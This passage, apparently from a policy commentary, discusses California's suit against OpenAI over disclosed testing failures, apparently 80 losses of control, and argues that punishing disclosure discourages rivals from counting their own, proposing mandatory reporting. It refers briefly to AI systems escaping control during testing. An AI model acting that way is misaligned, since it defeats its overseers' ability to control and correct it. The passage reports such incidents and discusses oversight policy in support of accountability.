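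Bonta would have a weaker case without OpenAI's disclosures, which supports the argument that records are valuable. But other developers may respond to the suit by disclosing less. OpenAI's spokesperson complained to the Associated Press that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta can reply that disclosing an attack does not excuse it. Still, if a company that counts 80 failures is sued and a rival that never counted its own is not, the rival has little reason to start counting. California could reduce the advantage of not counting by requiring all large developers to record and report every loss of control during testing, and by penalising those that fail to look for it.
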